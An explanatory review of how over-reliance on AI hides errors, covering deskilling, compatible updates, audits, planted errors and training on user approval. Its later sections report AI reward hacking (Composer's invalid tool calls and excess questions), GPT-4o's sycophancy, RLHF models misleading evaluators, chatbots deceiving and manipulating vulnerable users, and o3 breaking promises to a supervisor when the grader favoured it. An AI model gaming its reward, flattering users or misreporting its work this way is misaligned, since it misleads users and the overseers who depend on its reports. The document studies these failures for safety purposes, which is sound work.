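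Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year observational study in which detection without AI did not decline, though they note that doctors could have improved with time anyway. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study's result a reassuring signal. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. A 2026 review of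 clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower and did not finish the coding tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

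How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Seven developers asked it only conceptual questions and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four had it write all their code and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code and averaged 24%, despite sending 5 to 15 queries each. A system that treated frequent queries as a sign of careful use would have wrongly classified this last group. The groups were very small, and because the developers chose their own approach, weaker programmers may have relied on the AI more to begin with.

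In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, making AI help cheaper led people to ask for it more, and those who asked for it did worse once it was removed. But people who struggle with puzzles are also more likely to ask for help, so the help may not have caused their worse performance.

When users lose skill, their results can get worse even though their trust stays perfectly calibrated. Suppose someone is right 86% of the time by hand and the system is right 80% of the time. Okamura and Yamada's rule would trigger a warning against relying on the system. If the user's own accuracy slips to 75% through lack of practice, relying on the system becomes the better choice and the warnings stop. The user now relies on the system appropriately but is right 80% of the time, down from 86%. To detect the loss of skill, a developer would have to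 test users without the system from time to time.

### Updates that break what users have learned

Much of what users have learned about when a system fails can stop being true when the provider updates the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make worse decisions than before.

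They tested the idea in an online game in which people and an AI called Marvin decided whether objects were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything also earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

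After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players the update was *compatible*, meaning that it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For other players, Marvin failed on objects that it had previously got right. Compatible updates improved the team's performance, but incompatible ones lowered it below what players achieved with the old, less accurate version.

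A player who knows the old Marvin's weakness accepts 80 of every 100 objects, all of them right, and earns $3.20. If the new Marvin's 15 errors all fall among the objects this player accepts, the player gets 65 right and 15 wrong, and earns only 20 cents per 100 objects until they notice the change. The penalty for mistakes was set high to imitate high-stakes work. With a smaller penalty, an incompatible update would do less damage and could still be worthwhile.

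Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}$$

They then trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, giving the second model in each pair 25 times as much data. The second model performed better every time, but its compatibility, the share of the first model's correct predictions that it also got right, was only 40% to 76%.

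Developers can reduce this by changing how they train the new version. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, so new errors counted for more than old ones. This made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which further compatibility meant a smaller improvement over the old version.

These were small classifiers with one right answer per case, but the measure would also work for AI assistant tasks with checkable answers. A provider could add the measure to the performance report users see after an update.

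A compatible update is safer, but users may miss its benefits. In the game, pressing "compute" earned nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so players could not tell from the score whether the answers they declined were correct. A player who always pressed "compute" for blue squares would not learn from the score that Marvin now got the large ones right. Similarly, the programmer who kept rewriting the coding assistant's database queries would have had to accept and test a few to find out that they had improved.

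## How over-reliance hides the errors that would correct it

Users who reject a system's output may miss its improvements, but users who accept everything can't tell when it has got worse. If the system gets information about its errors only from these users' overrides, it can't detect the decline either.

Let *e* be the share of output that is wrong, *c* the share that users check, and *d* the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. If users override only the errors they find, then

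$$\text{override rate} = c \times d \times e$$

In the table, users check every output at launch. Over time they check only one in five, and later an update doubles the error rate.

| | At launch | Users check less | Errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Share checked (*c*) | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a check finds an error (*d*) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Override rate | 8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
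| Wrong output that users accept, as a share of all output | 2% | 8.4% | 16.8% |

After the update, the system makes twice as many errors as at launch, but users override it less than half as often. Anyone who judges it by its override rate will think it has improved. If users also overrode some correct outputs, all three override rates would be higher, but the pattern would be much the same.

An 80% chance of finding an error may be too high an estimate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's suggestions on questions where the AI had low confidence, and they adopted 61% of the wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion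 was right, very experienced and inexperienced radiologists both rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated 46% correctly and the inexperienced ones 20%.

### How the loop settles at high reliance

A system that treats a low override rate as a sign of reliability will explain and warn less. Users then check less, and the override rate falls again. Okamura and Yamada point out that people who over-trust a system get no new evidence until they change their behaviour.

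Whether checking dies out depends on how many new checks each override leads to. Suppose users check only when the system warns them, and each override makes the system add enough warnings to prompt *k* checks the following week. Each check leads to an override with probability *d* × *e*, so

$$c_{\text{next week}} = k \times d \times e \times c_{\text{this week}}$$

up to a maximum of 100%. If *k* × *d* × *e* is below 1, checking dies out, much as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person.

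At launch, 8% of checks find an error. If each override prompts ten more checks, each check leads to an average of 0.8 more (*k* × *d* × *e* = 0.8), so checking falls by a fifth every week. After ten weeks, users check 11% of the output and override less than 1%. If the error rate then doubles, *k* × *d* × *e* rises to 1.6 and checking returns to 100% in about five weeks. If each override prompted only six checks, checking would keep falling even after the error rate doubled.

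Checking less can be the right choice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out when an AI's drafts are worth checking. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. But with ten checks per override, the loop above makes checking die out whenever the error rate is below 12.5%. That threshold depends only on *k* and *d*, not on the time lost to a missed error. At error rates between 0.85% and 12.5%, the loop therefore eliminates checks that are worth making.

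Lijo also tested how an AI model reviewing drafts against company filings responds to a false error rate. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit costs, so people might not respond as sharply.

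Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the cancers in the inserted cases. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work.

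The two settings differed in other ways; for example, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people in baggage-screening experiments also miss more targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of people checking an AI's output, *d* will fall as the system improves, and people will stop checking sooner than the model predicts.

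*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that a decline in disagreements may mean people are deferring to the AI more, particularly if they also spend less time on each review. Developers therefore can't assume that fewer disagreements mean better output. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tracks agreement between people and AI as one way to monitor radiology software when the true diagnosis isn't available. Agreement is useful for this if radiologists reach their views independently, but if they simply defer to the AI, agreement will be high however bad the AI is.

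### When users dismiss every warning

Too many warnings can also stop people from checking. Suppose a system treats each dismissed warning as a sign of over-trust and responds by adding more warnings. If most of the output is right, most of the warnings are false alarms, so users learn to dismiss them. The system then warns even more, and users accept wrong output without checking.

The best evidence comes from hospitals and clinics. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders that software showed to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners, for things like vaccines and routine tests. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated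 an earlier one for the same patient.

If the extra reminders caused all of that 30% drop, clinicians would act on the most reminders when they received about three per visit. With five per visit, they would act on fewer in total than with two. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a particular reminder over time, since acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after launch. This suggests that redesigning a warning to look new will help less than cutting repeats. The researchers could not tell which reminders were useful, so some of the drop in acceptance of repeated reminders may have been good judgement.

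Overrides can also rise over many years. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two large medical centres in which doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

### Selective labels

Statisticians call data like these override logs *selectively labelled*. A label is the true outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court.

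D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI would choose borrowers better than its loan officers did. When the officers approved a loan that the AI would have refused, repayment records showed who was right. When they refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The more such refusals there are, the less anyone can say about the AI's performance.

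An AI assistant's log has no correctness labels for the answers that nobody checked. Suppose users check 2,000 of 10,000 answers and find 160 errors. Even if those checks missed nothing, the other 8,000 answers could all be right or all be wrong, so based on the log alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 81.6%.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that in early 2024, prescription review software at a Shanghai hospital flagged two to four inappropriate doses of one nasal spray each month. In April, pharmacists revised the software's dosage rules for young children, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors did not go ahead with about 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason that year, which suggests that many inappropriate doses had gone unflagged before the revision.

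*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in missing labels with experts' judgements in cases where the experts consistently agree. That is reasonable if they agree because they know the answer. But if users consistently accept an assistant's output because they have stopped checking it, the method would label their shared mistakes as correct.

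*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers, because one might label a case that another would leave unlabelled. If similar tasks go to both careful and careless users, the careful users' checks can reveal errors that the careless ones miss. This works only if some users still check and the two groups' tasks are similar.

### Predictions that make themselves true

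A system that sets its warnings according to how many overrides it expects also affects how many it gets. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, where a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it, so the prediction helps make itself true. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the prediction becomes false.

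Economists studied this problem in the 1950s. Let *R*(*ŷ*) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction *ŷ*. A prediction comes true if

$$\hat y = R(\hat y)$$

If *R* is continuous and both numbers lie between 0 and 1, at least one such prediction always exists. In the weekly model above, a predicted override rate of *ŷ* leads to an actual rate of

$$R(\hat y) = d \times e \times \min(1,\; k\hat y)$$

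With ten checks per override and an error rate of 10%, the only override rate the system can predict correctly is zero. It predicts no overrides, so it gives no warnings, and users make no overrides. With an error rate of 20%, it can predict two rates correctly, zero and 16%. A system that predicts even slightly more than zero will move towards 16%, but one that has stopped warning altogether will stay at zero.

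A machine learning model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, mainly that the data don't change too much when the model does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to doubt the model even if a better one exists.

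*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can go badly wrong when labels are also selective. In one example, every person has a good outcome, but the model accepts only the one in ten who have a certain feature. The model is then retrained on the people it accepted, all of whom have the feature and did well. Retraining gives the feature as much weight as possible, so the model predicts with high confidence that the other nine in ten would do badly. If it had been trained on everyone's outcomes, it would have learned to ignore the feature.

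One remedy is to assume a plausible range for the missing labels and train the model for the worst case within it. In a simulation of lending, this worked almost as well as having all the labels. An assistant could do something similar. Suppose users check 20% of its output and find errors amounting to 1.6% of all output. If between 5% and 30% of the unchecked output is wrong, the overall error rate is between 5.6% and 25.6%, and the assistant should base its warnings on the higher figure. The developer still needs evidence for the assumed range, and the simplest way to get it is to check a random sample of the output.

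### Random audits

An audit sample is a set of cases chosen at random for careful checking, regardless of how much the user trusts the system. If auditors check *n* cases and the true error rate is *e*, the standard error of their estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

For 200 checks out of 10,000 outputs and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, so the estimated error rate will usually fall between 6% and 14%. That is precise enough to notice if the error rate doubles to 20%. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of checks, so 200 would work nearly as well for a million outputs.

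At ten minutes each, 200 checks take about 33 hours. The users in the table who checked one output in five would need ten times as long for 10,000 outputs, and their overrides were still misleading.

Small changes take many more checks to detect. To distinguish an error rate of 12% from one of 10% reliably, each audit would need nearly 4,000 checks. Splitting 200 checks across ten types of task leaves 20 for each, with a standard error of 6.7 points. Rare errors are also hard to rule out. If auditors find no errors in 200 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. Lijo calculates that showing the rate is below 0.85%, the level at which checking stops being worthwhile in the earlier example, would take 352 checks without an error.

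Auditors miss errors too. If they find only 80% of them, an audit will estimate a true error rate of 10% as 8%. To avoid being swayed by the AI, auditors can work out their own answer before they see the AI's, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for anyone who oversees an AI system. Someone also has to read users' work to audit it, so a provider needs a lawful basis and may have to leave out confidential material.

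The feedback loop ends if the system bases its warnings on the audited error rate instead of the override rate. Users may still check less over time, but this will no longer make the system look more reliable.

### Planted errors

A developer can also insert known errors and see whether users catch them, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. This measures *c* × *d*, the share of errors that users catch, which can't be calculated from the log. Suppose users who check one output in five override 16 of 100 planted errors. Dividing their ordinary override rate of 1.6% by 16% gives the true error rate, 10%. If errors double, the override rate rises to 3.2%, and dividing by 16% gives 20%.

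With only 100 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the share caught runs from about 10% to 24%, which puts the error rate between about 7% and 16%. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If users caught planted errors twice as often as real ones, they would catch 32 of the 100, and the estimated error rate would be 5% instead of 10%.

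For years, airports have projected images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-ray pictures of real bags, then told screeners that the threat was artificial. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many of these planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of projected threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners may therefore catch less than 88% of real threats.

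Planted errors can also make people more careful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. Extra trials with a known target helped the students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. But when all the planted targets were one letter, the students got no better at finding the other. Planting invented citations in an assistant's answers might likewise help users notice invented citations but not a missing exception in a contract.

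The benefit seemed to come mainly from making targets appear more common, which conflicts with calibrated trust. If an assistant is wrong 0.5% of the time and the developer plants errors in another 1% of its output, users will see three times as many errors as the assistant makes. The system should therefore reveal each planted error as soon as the user has decided, and leave it out of the performance record. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback anyway, and their planted targets still helped when people received it.

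Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports that adopted planted threats detected more threats than airports that didn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. Office workers might like the practice less. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. People may also learn to catch the test errors instead of the real ones.

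A planted error must never reach a customer or a live system. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names and numbers and keep the test cases out of the official reports. With an assistant that sends emails or edits files itself, a planted error is safe only if the system can block the action after the user approves it.

### Delayed outcomes and a minimum level of checking

Some errors come to light without any checking, such as when accepted code crashes or a customer disputes a bill. In breast cancer screening, errors can come to light through *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, reviewed 158 of these in a Dutch city. The previous screening had missed 26% of them through a technical or human error. Another 58% had shown no suspicious signs at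 that screening, and 16% were invisible on X-rays even at diagnosis.

Delayed outcomes reveal errors that everyone accepted at the time, but someone has to work out whether the original decision was wrong. They can also arrive too late. The Nijmegen screenings were two years apart, and a provider could replace an AI model several times in that period. Many errors never come to light, so finding none doesn't show that a system has no problems.

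A safeguard that takes less work is to set a minimum level of explanations and warnings that the system always shows, however few overrides it gets. If this keeps users checking 20% of the output, a doubling of errors will double the override rate from 1.6% to 3.2%. A developer will notice the increase if they compare the rate with last month's rather than with the 8% at launch.

But a minimum level of warnings does not guarantee a minimum level of checking, since people may not act on what they see, as with Okamura and Yamada's reliability gauge. A system could instead withhold its answer on a random 2% of tasks until users record their own, and someone could then investigate the cases where the two differ. Users may find this annoying, and it works only for tasks they can do themselves. On other tasks, errors may stay hidden unless the provider pays for an audit.

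## When the system is trained on users' approval

The adaptations described so far change what a system shows around its answers. Developers can also use the log of ratings, acceptances and edits to train the model, which changes the answers themselves. An error that a user accepts without noticing then counts as a success, and training makes similar errors more likely.

### From a logged click to a new model

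Training on approval repeats five steps:

1. The software logs an event, such as a thumbs-down or a press of the Tab key.
2. The developer converts the event into a number, the reward.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like those with high rewards become more likely.
4. The developer tests the new version, often on a small group of users as well as on fixed tasks.
5. The new version replaces the old one, and users' responses to it supply the next round of data.

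A common method for step 3 is the policy gradient. In its basic form, the model's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model produces output *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward that output earned. Outputs with a positive reward become more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. Whether an output was correct matters only if the developer has built correctness into *R*.

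Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, began training this way with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns an average of

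$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Mozannar and colleagues used a separate model to hide unpromising suggestions, whereas Cursor trains Tab not to produce them. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The policy gradient needs outputs from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025, when Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

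The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to read. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

The definition of a rejection matters too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop in which the editor logs a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The students in Hutchison and colleagues' experiment took longer than that on average. Professional programmers are probably faster, but a ten-second limit would still count some careful acceptances as rejections, and so favour suggestions that people accept at a glance.

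### How Composer gamed its reward

By March 2026, Cursor was also training Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if it shows no significant decline on a set of tests.

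Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Training raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Both gains are modest, but the first is more convincing than a rise in acceptance would be, because it counts only edits that users kept.

Composer also found two ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

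The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often. Users might have thought the agent was just being careful, but Cursor noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

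Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. In a simulated task, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but people who need working code complain, and their complaints reveal the trick. This argument applies to both of Composer's tricks, since each left users without the edit they wanted, but not to errors that users never notice. For example, the programmer who stopped reading the coding assistant's tests would have rewarded it for tests that pass whether or not the code works.

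### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release finished the next day, a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

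OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. OpenAI trains its chat models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

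Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

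A main signal can lose influence without anyone deciding to reduce its weight. Suppose it has a weight of 3 and two other signals have a weight of 1 each, so it makes up 60% of the total weight. If developers add two more signals with a weight of 1 each, its share falls to 43%.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the users who tried the new version in the A/B test liked it. But the A/B test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably also reward it in the test.

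Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and the release process had no specific test for it, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI chose to trust the users' positive response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider a trial phase for volunteers, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

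OpenAI kept using user feedback but said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover that advice was bad, but users who never find out may stay satisfied.

### Answers that convince people without being right

Experiments had already shown that training on approval can make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is modelled on people's judgements. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

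They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which were which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The question-answering model had two versions, one with a reward based on judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward based on people's general preferences between chatbots.

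| | Outputs people approved | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved more of their output. The over-reliance rate (last column) rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. With the specific reward, people judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance.

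The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds) than on those from the original (540 seconds), so they hadn't become careless.

For programs, the model was rewarded in training for passing the two simplest tests in a benchmark, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test that evaluators wrote, even where they passed fewer of the benchmark's own tests than the original model's programs did (27% compared with 58%). They were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on testing. On the questions, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

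When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models had about 7 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in current systems.

### Targeting the users who are easiest to please

A chatbot usually has little information about hired raters, but it can learn a lot about its users from what they write. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback would lead a chatbot to exploit this information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, the new version talked to more simulated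 users and received new ratings.

The conversations came from four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as violence or drug use.
- In booking chats, the assistant's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking.
- In political chats, users' questions revealed their opinions.

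In the first experiments, every user gave higher ratings to at least some harmful or dishonest responses. Within a few rounds, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of bad choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Those users' profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and still gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. Treating the two groups differently earned the chatbot the highest ratings from both.

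Average scores can easily miss such behaviour. The trained chatbots often did no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the differences between their scores disappeared when 2% of users were easily influenced. An audit sample of 200 real conversations would include about four with such users, while a standard test might include none.

Two safeguards had mixed results. One was adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the public tests, which could give developers false confidence.

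The other safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking chats it led the chatbot to stop claiming that bookings had succeeded and start discouraging users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Both the filter and users were less likely to catch this.

The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. It shows what training can do with such ratings, but not how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result makes this less important, since a small minority of such users is enough.

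### Following the grader instead of the user

More recent research examines whether training makes a model pursue the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that serves users behaves the same way as one that serves the grader, so the researchers had to make what users want conflict with what the grader rewards.

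The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They made pairs of copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Any difference between the two copies' code showed whose preference the model followed.

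Across 14 coding evaluations, versions from later in training followed the grader more strongly, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over training.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The model then had to break the promise or leave its task unfinished. One copy had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had read the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

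| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. On one choice of coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

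None of these models learned from real users' clicks, so the experiment didn't test what happens when users' approval supplies the reward. In that case, a reward-seeking model might pursue signs of approval at the expense of what users need. The experiment does show that the late version of o3 could be honest mainly when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a good score on an honesty test may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere.

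### Retraining on outcomes the model helped cause

In medicine, a prediction that makes itself true can corrupt the data for the next model. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who trust it may switch from treatment to palliative care. If the patient then dies, the prediction is recorded as correct.

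Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 100 of whom would die even with treatment. A model with a false-positive rate of 20% wrongly predicts death for 180 of the other 900. If doctors always follow the model and all 180 die, the hospital records 280 deaths and no false positives. A new model trained on this record will learn that patients like those 180 usually die.

Adam and colleagues simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, assuming that every false prediction of death came true if doctors followed it. In one test, they set the model's initial false-positive rate to 20% and retrained it up to 50 times. They adjusted its threshold each time to keep the rate at 20% on the recorded data, but the rate on uncorrupted test data kept rising.

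The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed almost flat. The ranking barely changed even as the model predicted death for more people, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

Keeping the old model is not a good solution either. A model never updated after 1997 did better in later years than one retrained on corrupted records, but worse than one retrained on accurate records. Retraining on all the data, including the original records, slowed the rise in false positives compared with retraining on only the latest batch. The rise was also much smaller when doctors were sceptical of the model.

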